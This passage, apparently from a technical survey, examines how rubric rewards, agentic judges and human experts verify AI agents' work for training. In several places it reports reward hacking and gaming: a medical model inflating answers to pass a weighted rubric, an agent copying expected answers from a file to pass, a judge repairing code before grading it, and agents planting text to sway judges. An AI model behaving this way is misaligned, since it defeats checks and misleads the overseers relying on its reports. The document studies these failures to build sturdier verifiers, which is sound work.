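|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training with the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shorter answers barely helped, but grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The paper's proposed method, shown in the last row, rewrites each group as one description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the whole group. This method does hardly better than one overall score, which is simpler to set up.

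None of these rewards restored the appropriateness of the untrained model. Training the model to imitate example answers released with the same rubric data, without reinforcement learning, brought appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35. This beat every rubric reward in the table on appropriateness with no apparent loss of coverage, but it lowered scores on a science benchmark. For a medical assistant of this size, the experiment supports training on good example answers more than it supports using any of the rubric rewards.

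The team also found a way to spot the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase did. The same test works on the margin rubric. Replacing the correct margin with a wrong one lowers the score by 5 points, while adding a summary, a chart, risks and next steps raises it by 8.

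Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum but ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a trick that satisfies one common criterion. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score, as graded by the stronger judge, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly, and the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. A must-pass criterion should never be ignored, because without criterion 1, C would beat B by 0.85 to 0.55.

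Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose, because the policy favoured the aspects with the most criteria. To fix this, they compare answers on each aspect separately before combining the results. In the margin rubric, this would keep the five presentation criteria from outweighing everything else merely because of their number.

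Another option is to stop training when the model stops improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect this without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rose while training was improving the model and peaked within 100 steps of the best score from the panel. The reward from the weak training judge kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

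### What the author did not foresee

A common objection to rubrics, which the experiments partly support, is that they reward only what their author thought of. In the medical editing experiment, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the answer's score because no criterion forbade it. A memo can also go wrong in far more ways than anyone could list. *The Verification Horizon* concludes more broadly that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, because a stronger policy finds gaps that a weaker one did not.

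But missing criteria are only part of the problem, because the medical model lost much less appropriateness when the same criteria were combined differently. Longer lists of faults have not helped much so far. Removing the pitfalls made no difference to Gunjal and colleagues' results, and the failure clauses added only 2.3 points of appropriateness, which could be due to chance. The pitfalls came from a model that had to guess what would go wrong, so criteria based on faults in the policy's actual answers may work better. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defective rubrics before training starts.

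Rubric writers can also fail to foresee good work. Suppose an agent notices that the accounts put $300,000 of 2025 costs in the wrong year and correctly reports a margin of 8.5%. It would fail the must-pass criterion and get no reward, while an agent that copied the error would pass. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone review a sample of the attempts that fail only a must-pass criterion. To catch cases where the rubric rewards poor work, a judge or expert who hasn't seen it should regularly compare new attempts with those of the untrained model. If the rubric score keeps rising while the new attempts do worse in these comparisons, the developer should stop training and revise the rubric.

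## Using an agent as judge to inspect files, state and history

Suppose a user asks a personal assistant to track their February spending and update the report on their house fund. The agent makes 19 tool calls and replies that it has updated the report. The reply gives little evidence for most of the 30 criteria in the task's rubric. It doesn't show what the report contains, whether the figures match the bank's data or which accounts the agent looked at. A judge that reads only the reply has to guess or take the agent's word for it.

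*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a text-only judge called Autorubric on 100 agent attempts, giving it the request, the rubric and the final reply for each. The judge passed about 17% of the criteria that the agent had failed and failed about 31% of those the agent had met.

Reading the finished work isn't always enough to catch cheating. Scale AI describes an agent that was supposed to write two financial risk reports but found the file with the expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed, and only the history of the agent's actions could show that it had done no analysis.

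An agentic judge looks for this evidence itself. It can open a spreadsheet, recompute a total, query the database and search the trajectory before it gives a verdict.

### Sauron on the house-fund task

Sanayei and colleagues use the house-fund task to explain Sauron, their agentic judge. Three of the criteria need different kinds of evidence:

- The stored goal for the house fund is $20,000. The final state can settle this.
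- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved. This needs both the final state and the trajectory.
- The agent consulted the Chase account before it reported the total. Only the trajectory shows the order.

Sauron then works in four steps:

1. **It groups the criteria.** A small model puts criteria that probably need the same evidence into one group, with at most 12 in each. The Amazon and Chase criteria belong together because both depend on the Chase account data. The small model also writes a short summary of the attempt with suggestions of where to look, but the summary can't count as evidence.
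2. **It queries the state and the trajectory.** Both stay outside the judge's context, and an investigator (one per group) retrieves small pieces. A broad query finds the right entry and a targeted one reads it. A tool's response can't exceed 24,000 characters. Here, the investigator reads a goal of $20,000 in the state, an Amazon total of $1,147 in the report and one of $1,832.48 in the account data. It then finds the event where the agent reported the total and confirms that the Chase look-up came earlier.
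3. **It checks each claim against its source.** The investigator submits a claim, its type and its location, such as `budget.house_fund.goal`. A separate component fetches the source. If the claim is exact, a program compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, for instance that the report blames overspending on one-off Amazon purchases, a separate model call sees only the claim and the cited passage. A claim that the agent emailed the report fails because nobody can retrieve the source it cites.
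4. **It gives verdicts with receipts.** The investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion, and Sauron accepts it only if verified claims support it. The agent meets the criteria on the goal and the Chase account but fails the one on the Amazon total. Each verdict comes with a receipt listing the claims and their locations, so a person can check it later.

Showing that something did not happen takes more care, because a search that returns no matches may have missed the relevant part of the trajectory. Sauron checks every recorded tool call to establish that the agent never called a certain tool.

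If an investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as failed and notes that the evidence is missing. This default is sensible in an evaluation. It caused only two wrong verdicts in the trial below. In training, however, it could penalize long attempts merely for being hard to search, so it would be better to drop the affected criteria for every attempt in the group.

### The trial on 100 episodes

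Claude Opus 4.8 made the 100 attempts in a simulated environment of personal data, working on requests such as auditing someone's subscriptions. Two people labelled each of the 2,586 criteria and agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The agent failed about 30% of the criteria.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with Autorubric and three judges that look beyond the reply:

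- **Archipelago** compares snapshots of the environment from before and after the attempt. A model then reads the reply and the changed files, one criterion at a time.
- **Agent-as-a-Judge** finds files and retrieves parts of the trajectory in a fixed sequence of steps, originally meant for code-generation tasks.
- **Gandalf**, from Dücker and colleagues, is an agent that decides for itself what to inspect. It runs inside the environment where the graded agent worked, so it can open files in their original formats and call the same tools, but its tools can't change the work. *Gandalf the Grader*, the page for the software, contrasts this with judges that first turn everything into text, which works poorly for complex Excel or PowerPoint files. Gandalf doesn't receive the trajectory by default.

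These are the results when every judge used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 here treats a failed criterion as the thing to find. The false acceptance and false rejection rates are approximate and apply to single criteria:

| Judge | Sees trajectory | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Yes | 0.96 | 3% | 2% | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | No | 0.92 | 6% | 4% | $3.88 |
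| Archipelago | No | 0.92 | 8% | 4% | $20.58 |
| Autorubric | No | 0.65 | 17% | 31% | $0.76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | 0.52 | 14% | 60% | $2.35 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had access to both the files and the trajectory, but it did little better than a judge that marked every criterion as failed, which would have an F1 of 0.46. The fixed steps in Agent-as-a-Judge probably suit code better than personal data.

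Sauron had the highest F1 with all eight models its developers tried, though its lead over Gandalf was small, averaging 0.03. The lead was largest on criteria about how the agent worked (0.97 against 0.90 with GPT-5.6 Sol), as expected of a judge that can read the trajectory. The test conditions somewhat favoured Sauron. Dücker and colleagues designed Gandalf to receive written guidance about the type of work it grades, but it received none in the trial. Sauron's developers had used 50 other episodes from the same collection to choose its claim types and search budgets.

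Even these low error rates would make an all-or-nothing reward unreliable. If errors were independent, Sauron would wrongly fail at least one criterion in 47% of attempts that met all 26 criteria (the average number here), and Gandalf would do so in 68%. Real errors probably cluster in certain rubrics, which would lower these figures.

The team then removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed, testing on a separate mixture of 860 verdicts. Taking away the trajectory lowered F1 by 0.15. Turning off the claim checks lowered it by only 0.03 and made the judge 40% cheaper. Putting the whole trajectory into the judge's context raised F1 by 0.01 but tripled the cost. Most of the benefit comes from letting the judge look things up in the trajectory, and the claim checks that give the paper its title matter less. They might matter more against an agent that has learned to mislead its judge.

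Sanayei and colleagues also reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the human labels. In 48 of them, Sauron read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, it failed a report that gave the next Amazon Prime billing date as "May 22" because the criterion required May 22, 2026. In another case Sauron was too lenient and accepted separate debt payments of $1,470 and $570 where the criterion asked for the total of $2,040. Only three disagreements were about the evidence itself. With a judge this good, a developer would probably gain more by rewording the rubric than by improving the search.

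### Planting faults to test the judges

Some important failures are rare in real attempts, so the team also created examples of them. They used recorded attempts to create 637 pairs, each with one faulty version and one clean version, covering 13 kinds of fault. In some pairs, they deleted a tool call that the task required or moved it to after the final reply. In others, they added a claim that the agent had done something it hadn't, or removed a value from the final state that a tool had reported saving.

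| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms on clean versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |
| Autorubric with the full trajectory | 84% | 13% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% |
| Gandalf with the full trajectory | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% |

The low scores at the bottom are unsurprising, since those judges don't receive the trajectory and many of the faults are visible only there. For faults where a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state, Gandalf with the full trajectory flagged clean attempts slightly more often than faulty ones. It could have checked the state, but apparently it often relied on the tool's message instead. Sauron caught all of these faults with no false alarms.

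This test is easier than it looks, though. Each faulty attempt came with a single criterion aimed at the planted fault, so the judge only had to check for that fault. Several kinds of fault also closely match Sauron's list of claim types, such as whether a call happened, in what order, and whether the state reflects it. The team also notes that no agent had been trained to get past Sauron, which limits the test.

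Results were more modest on TRAIL, a collection of 148 trajectories in which annotators marked 841 real errors. On 117 attempts at general research questions, Sauron found 73% of the marked locations, compared with 53% for Gandalf. Sauron identified both the location and the kind of error in 44% of cases. On the 31 coding attempts, the corresponding figures for Sauron were 43% and 10%. Sauron cost about twice as much as Gandalf here, because ruling out a category of error can require reading the entire trajectory.

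### Judging a web page by using it

Some faults in a web page appear only when someone uses it. For example, a dropdown menu may look right in a screenshot but fail to open.

*The Verification Horizon* compares judges of web pages written by agents. One of them, the static judge, reads the source code and screenshots and scores the page against a checklist. The Qwen team tested it on 671 tasks and eight models. Its ranking of the models was close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the judge model, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Random guessing would agree about a third of the time if both the judge and the people could call a tie.

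A reward has to distinguish between individual attempts, so agreement on single comparisons matters more for training than how well a judge ranks models. The judge model that ranked models better agreed less often on single comparisons, so, as with the patch scorers, a good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

The interactive judge operates the page in three stages:

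1. A planner receives the checklist and information about the page, such as its buttons and keyboard shortcuts. It writes a complete list of actions in one go: click here, fill in this form, scroll, press this key.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen, changes to the page and any error messages.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording along with the source code, and scores the page against the checklist.

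A fully agentic judge would choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. The team decided against this because it costs more and because one mistaken click can throw off everything after it. But a planner that lists its actions in advance can't react to surprises. If a pop-up covers the page after the first click, the remaining actions may test nothing.

When the team trained a model against static judges, the model learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores without improving the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the model did better on held-out tasks. The team attributes this to the interactive judge's reward depending on what the page does when it runs. That probably explains most of the difference, but the interactive judge also reads the source code, so extra code could still affect its scores.

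The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts at each task as training examples. A model trained on these examples improved from 78 to 84 on a human-graded internal benchmark. The team did not compare them with examples chosen by the static judge, so the result shows that the selection worked but not that it worked because the judge operated the pages.

When the interactive judge scored the same recordings repeatedly, a model's rating varied with a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points. For comparison, the two models tested were about 40 points apart. Each rating averages over 300 tasks. A training run uses the scores for single pages, which would vary much more.

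### Five prompts for judging a whole repository

The Qwen team used an agent to judge entire projects that another agent had built from a written specification. The judge turns the specification into a checklist, examines the project, and returns the share of items that pass and an overall score out of ten.

To measure the judge, the team took 104 tasks based on existing projects and collected up to four attempts at each from different models. They used the original project's tests as an approximate answer key. The first measure is how often the attempt the judge rated highest also did best on the tests. The second, Kendall's τ, compares pairs of attempts at the same task. A pair counts +1 if the judge ranks it in the same order as the tests, −1 if it ranks it in the opposite order and 0 if it gives a tie, and τ is the average over all pairs.

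The first prompt simply told the judge to write a checklist, review the code and report. The judge mostly read the code and passed anything that looked plausible. The team then wrote five revisions, each meant to fix a problem they had seen:

| Prompt | Main change | Picked the best attempt | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Run tests instead of only reading | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| v2 | Check that the whole program works | 63.9% | 0.420 |
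| v3 | Stay in the role of a judge | 62.4% | 0.440 |
| v4 | Read only the code that is needed | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| v5 | Add long lists of rules and forbidden commands | 59.6% | 0.471 |

In the first version, the judge tested individual functions but not the whole program, so a project could score highly even if a failed import made it crash on start-up. The second version added end-to-end checks.

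With that version, the judge sometimes fixed bugs in the project and then graded the repaired code. It also ran the tests that came with the project instead of writing its own, and it excused failures by arguing that the project's different behaviour was acceptable. The third version prohibited all of this. The fourth dealt with the judge reading so much code that it lost track of what it was checking.

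The fifth version, the most detailed prompt, picked the best attempt less often than v4. The team concludes that too many instructions overwhelm the model, and that the right amount of detail depends on how well the judge follows instructions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 104 tasks, the 7.8-point drop is about eight tasks, and τ hardly changed. When the team later compared judge models, what appears to be the same model with the same v4 prompt picked the best attempt only 62.6% of the time, so a five-point difference can arise without any change to the prompt.

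The team also prefers the judge's overall score to the share of checklist items passed, saying it follows the test results much more closely. Their figures are mixed, since the checklist share correlated better with the tests for v1, v2 and v3. The checklist share from v2 reached 0.62, slightly above the 0.60 for the overall score from v4. It would be worth recording both and checking which is better for a given prompt.

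The choice of model mattered about as much as the prompt. With v4, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best attempt 70.4% of the time and had a τ of 0.579, while DeepSeek V4 Pro managed 54.5% and 0.420. Yet the two were almost equally good as filters. Attempts scored at 8 or above passed an average of 61.5% of the tests when Opus was the judge and 61.1% when DeepSeek was. A judge with mediocre rankings may therefore be good enough for discarding bad training examples, but reinforcement learning needs better rankings.

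So far the team has tested this judge only as a filter for training data. A model that scored 11.4 before training reached 23.5 after imitating 9,139 attempts that the judge had approved, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen attempts. The judge's selection helped a little, but training on about twice as much data helped more. Using all 19,050 attempts without the judge raised the score to 24.8.

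### Comparing ten attempts with VeriHarness

The judges described so far need a rubric or specification and examine one attempt at a time. The judge in *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhang behind Veritas) has no rubric or reference answer. It receives ten attempts at the same task and uses the differences between them to decide what to check.

Zhang and colleagues show that trusting the majority of ten attempts is risky for long tasks. They took ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of several hundred tasks in banking, law and consulting, and compared 1,692 claims in the answers. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt was right in 74% of cases, but the most common value was right in only 47%.

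VeriHarness therefore runs two investigations in separate contexts. One resolves disagreements between the attempts, and the other challenges what they all agree on. Suppose the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue in its final financial report. Two attempts give $100 million, a figure from a draft, and a third gives $120 million, from the final report.

1. The resolver sees that the amounts differ. It looks up the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million.
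2. The challenger looks at what nobody disputes. It checks the currency in the source and finds euros, not dollars.
3. A fresh context of the same model reads both sets of evidence. It picks the third attempt as the best starting point and writes a plan for correcting it.
4. VeriHarness makes the correction and delivers a report with 120 million euros, along with a record of the evidence.

The challenger has the harder job because no attempt contains the right answer to compare with. The team wrote it a library of skills, which are short descriptions of common mistakes and how to check for them. In one skill, the judge looks for documents that the task supplied but no attempt opened.

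The team tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks of office, spreadsheet and coding work. The judge was always the same model that had made the attempts. These are average scores:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| An agentic judge with the same tools but no fixed procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
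| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| The best of the ten, chosen with the official grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting barely helped. About half of VeriHarness's improvement from choosing among attempts came from access to the files, and the other half came from the procedure and skills. VeriHarness captured less than a third of the improvement that a perfect choice would have achieved.

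The two investigations worked better together than alone. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 54.3 with only the resolver, 52.6 with only the challenger and 56.1 with both. Almost all the gain from choosing an attempt came from tasks where the attempts disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, the gain was 6.1 points where the answers differed and 0.6 where they were the same.

VeriHarness isn't a training reward yet because it doesn't score each attempt. Giving the chosen attempt 1 and the others 0 would be a mistake, because if all ten attempts were correct, training would push the policy away from nine of them. It would be better to score each attempt by the share of checked claims it got right. In the revenue example, the two attempts with the draft figure would get 0 out of 2 and the third would get 1 out of 2, for its amount. Their advantages would be −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15.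 A majority vote on the amount would reverse these signs.

Suppose the challenger had missed the wrong currency and given all three attempts credit for it. The rewards would be 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but the advantages would be the same, because subtracting the group mean cancels an error that every attempt shares. The resolver is therefore much more useful than the challenger for this kind of training. The challenger's corrections could still be valuable as examples for the policy to imitate, because they contain answers the policy didn't find.

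### When the judge and the policy are the same model

Developers of the strongest models often have no better model to use as a judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same model can still catch its own mistakes. As a judge, it has access to alternatives that no single attempt covered, it has a narrower task, and it can check a specific claim against the source. Their results support this, since the judge improved on single attempts in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

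But because the challenger uses the same model as the attempts, it also shares their blind spots. The team examined errors that all ten attempts had made and the challenger had approved. In about 70% of them, the challenger had checked an intermediate result, which was correct, but the mistake was in a later step. It tended to stop checking where the attempts had stopped. However, it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had got right.

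In training, it is dangerous for a judge to reject an attempt that avoids the policy's usual mistake. Suppose revenue should be reported in euros, and only one attempt in ten does so. If the judge assumes dollars, as the policy usually does, it rejects the only attempt with the right currency. Training reinforces systematic errors like this. A judge that has to look up the currency before rejecting an attempt is much less likely to make this error.

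Learning from past failures can reduce the blind spots. Zhang and colleagues let the judge model write its own skills after reading cases where the official grader had found mistakes. Starting from an empty skill library, this raised scores on new tasks by 11.0 points on the banking, law and consulting benchmark and by 5.7 points on a spreadsheet benchmark. On both, the model learned that a recalculation matching the attempts doesn't by itself confirm the answer. The model's weights didn't change, but the lessons depended on feedback from a grader with the right answers, so the method still needs outside labels.

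There is little evidence yet on how much it helps to use a judge from a different company than the model being trained. In the Sauron trial, all the attempts came from a Claude model. Three Claude judges wrongly passed 38, 48 and 60 criteria, while five judges from other developers wrongly passed between 21 and 63. The Claude counts fall within the range of the others, so the trial shows no obvious favouritism towards Claude's attempts. However, the trial used fixed attempts, and a policy in training would have many chances to find what a related judge overlooks.

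### Text that persuades the judge

Giving a judge more to inspect also gives the agent more places to influence it. The most obvious place is the final reply. Sauron's instructions forbid passing a criterion only because the agent claimed to have met it, in line with the rule that state counts for more than the agent's account. But the agent can also make claims in files, code comments and database notes. Sanayei and colleagues concede that text written to sway the judge could still mislead the parts of Sauron that rely on a model.

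A judge can also be swayed by the tests an agent wrote for its own project. If it runs them, it relies on the agent's opinion of what the project should do, which is one reason the Qwen team told its judge to write new ones. When the judge works in the agent's environment, as Gandalf does, it could end up using a program the agent has altered. Dücker and colleagues note that this setup requires keeping the agent and the judge apart. VeriHarness gives its judge read-only copies of the attempts in a sandbox without network access, which seems a good default.

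### What a verdict costs

Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol costs $2.98 per attempt, which is expensive for training. For a step with 1,024 attempts, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2, the verdicts alone would cost about $3,050. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much smaller model, they would cost about $80. Luna could inspect the evidence, and its F1 in the trial was 0.91. The text-only judge's F1 was 0.65, even though it used the larger model and cost almost ten times as much as Luna.

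Using VeriHarness to choose one of ten attempts costs $1.44 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. Correcting the chosen attempt as well roughly triples the cost. These prices depend on caching, which makes it cheap to read the same text repeatedly. Without caching, choosing would cost $5.40 and $13.06, respectively.

Grading time is less of a problem. Sauron graded ten attempts in 3.6 minutes when it graded eight at once, while Gandalf took 7.8 minutes.

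The main drawback of the saving with Luna is a rise in false acceptances, from about 3% of failed criteria to about 8%. This makes Luna a poor choice early in training, when false acceptances do the most damage. One compromise is to have the small model grade every attempt and the large model recheck the criteria on which attempts in the same group received different verdicts, because only those verdicts affect the update.

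## Using experts and users as the source of the verdict

Two of the memos about the firm's operating margin were acceptable. A script can confirm their figures, and a judge can confirm that both explain the fall in the margin. Neither can determine whether the finance director would prefer the full report with a chart or the half page of plain text. Her preference depends on what she needs the memo for, and she may not know which she prefers until she sees both.

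In software, too, a patch can work and still leave code that the next programmer will struggle to change. The people who maintain the project are the best judges of that. The verdict on such questions has to come from a person, either an expert whom the agent's developer pays to judge the work or the user who asked for it.

### Blind comparisons by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, which is built around expert verdicts. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional made. One task is to produce an illustrated guide to handling reservations at a private golf club in Hawaii.

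At least three people reviewed each task. One reviewer came from the same occupation and checked that a colleague could complete the task with the information supplied. The median task among the 220 that OpenAI released publicly takes an expert five hours.

A professional from the relevant occupation grades an attempt by reading the request and reference files, ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explaining the choice in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour. The graders could still sometimes guess the source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

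The first results used three attempts per task and three graders per attempt, or 1,980 comparisons per model. Patwardhan and colleagues paid at least $40 an hour, so grading one model must have cost at least $79,000.

### How often the experts agree

Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two experts' verdicts on the same comparison. Each is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Their agreement is

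$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

averaged over all comparisons. The experts' agreement was 70.8%. This is lower than it sounds, since a grader that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It receives the request, the files, two deliverables and a rubric that experts wrote and checked. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which the paper describes as only 5% below the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

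A verifier may be able to agree with an expert more than 71% of the time, the rate at which two experts agree with each other. If we ignore ties and assume that each expert has probability $p$ of picking the deliverable most experts would prefer, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.708 when $p$ is about 0.82. A grader that always picked the majority's choice would therefore agree with a single expert about 82% of the time.

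That calculation assumes every comparison is equally hard. If some are obvious and the rest are pure matters of taste, experts could still agree 71% of the time, but no grader could do better than 71%. The ceiling is between 71% and the calculated figure, so the automated grader falls 5 to 16 points short of it.

If experts disagree only because they make mistakes, a majority vote of three would pick the better deliverable about 92% of the time. If they disagree because their tastes differ, more votes won't help, and the two deliverables should get the same reward.

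The automated grader's job would probably be harder in training than in this test. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output higher. It agreed with experts most, and experts agreed with one another most, on weak models whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Attempts by a single policy are more alike than a weak model's work and a professional's. The grader also couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access or a programming language other than Python.

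### GDPval since its first results

In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress. Patwardhan and colleagues had expected this and suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of stronger models.

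The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) now lists scores on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, instead of wins and ties against professionals. The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. GPT-5.6 Sol has a rating of 1,748 and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, so Sol should win about 81% of their comparisons. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated the newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below Sol, so Astra should lose to Sol about 56% of the time. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but a gap between two models doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

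OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) finds that business use of the company's strongest models grew faster in departments where GDPval scores had improved more. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.69, so this is weak evidence that the benchmark predicts what people find useful.

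GDPval also leaves out much of what makes work fit a client's purpose. Its requests contain all the necessary context, and it excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues.

### Maintainers reviewing patches that pass

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked whether patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for the projects they were written for. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

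METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close. METR takes this to mean that the final decision is partly subjective, and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

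The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would be merged, or between a third and a half without the adjustment.

The adjustment corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones that they accept. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an observed merge rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, not the 50% that the adjustment gives.

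Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This suggests that false rejections are uncommon, but with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%.

### Wrong code or unmet conventions

The maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. All three reasons occurred among patches that had passed the tests, so the refusals can't all be about style.

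The mix also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 passed more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would merge hardly any more of its patches, and they rejected more of them for quality alone. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than the Anthropic models'.

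The maintainers' progress ratings suggest that most of the patches they refused needed more than finishing touches. Before any adjustment, 34.9% of all attempts passed the tests but were not good enough to merge. The figure drops to 23.8% if METR counts a patch as good enough when it is more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About a third of these refused patches were therefore nearly ready. But a low rating could reflect poor style as well as wrong behaviour.

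When a developer's verdict is used as a reward, the developer should record the reason for rejecting a patch. If the patch doesn't fix the issue, the tests falsely accepted it, and someone should add a test. If it breaks a convention, the penalty is fair only if the agent could have found that convention in the repository.

Using merge decisions directly as rewards would also add a lot of noise. If maintainers reject 32% of good patches at random, 95% of groups of eight good patches would contain at least one rejection.

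METR's agents had only one try, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents.

### Verdicts in engineers' reactions

Hiring reviewers is expensive, but people who use an agent judge it all the time without being asked. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team collected such verdicts from their company's senior software engineers, who used a coding assistant in their daily work.

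The team divides each conversation into rounds, each made up of one message from the engineer and the assistant's full response. The engineer's next message usually contains some judgement of that response. "No, revert it" is a clear rejection, and so is repeating the same request in different words. Moving on to a new requirement may imply approval.

A Qwen model labels each round as positive, neutral or negative. It has to quote the words that support its label and choose neutral when the label is uncertain. It separately records whether the engineer's reaction was fair. If the assistant did exactly what the engineer asked and the engineer still complained, the model labels the round negative but marks the complaint as unreasonable.

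This produced 535,737 labels from 125,528 trajectories. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers rarely praise good work and just give the next instruction. Complaints are much easier to interpret. The model assigned high confidence to 81.8% of the negative labels but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. Most complaints were about faulty execution (56.6%) or a misunderstood request (21.1%).

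These labels are cheap to collect and come from the engineers, who know what they wanted. But a model has to interpret their reactions, so the labels contain the model's errors as well as the engineers'.

### Training on approved and rejected stretches

An engineer usually sees only one attempt at a request, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. The Qwen team instead trained on the recorded conversations and tried three methods. The simplest imitates everything the assistant wrote. The second does the same but weights approved stretches at 1.2, neutral ones at 1.0 and rejected ones at 0.8.

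The third, Span-KTO, teaches the model to move away from rejected stretches. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before training. For a stretch $S$ that follows the context $x$, it calculates

$$r(S) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to the stretch, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability. A positive $r$ means that the stretch has become more likely. Training raises $r$ for approved stretches and lowers it for rejected ones, relative to a running average. The effect levels off once a stretch has moved far enough, which limits the influence of any single label. The model imitates neutral stretches as usual.

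Discarding the rejected stretches seems simpler, but it did worse than keeping them. The table shows the average score on three versions of SWE-bench for different weights:

| Weight of rejected stretches | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (imitate everything equally) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (discard them) | 37.2% |

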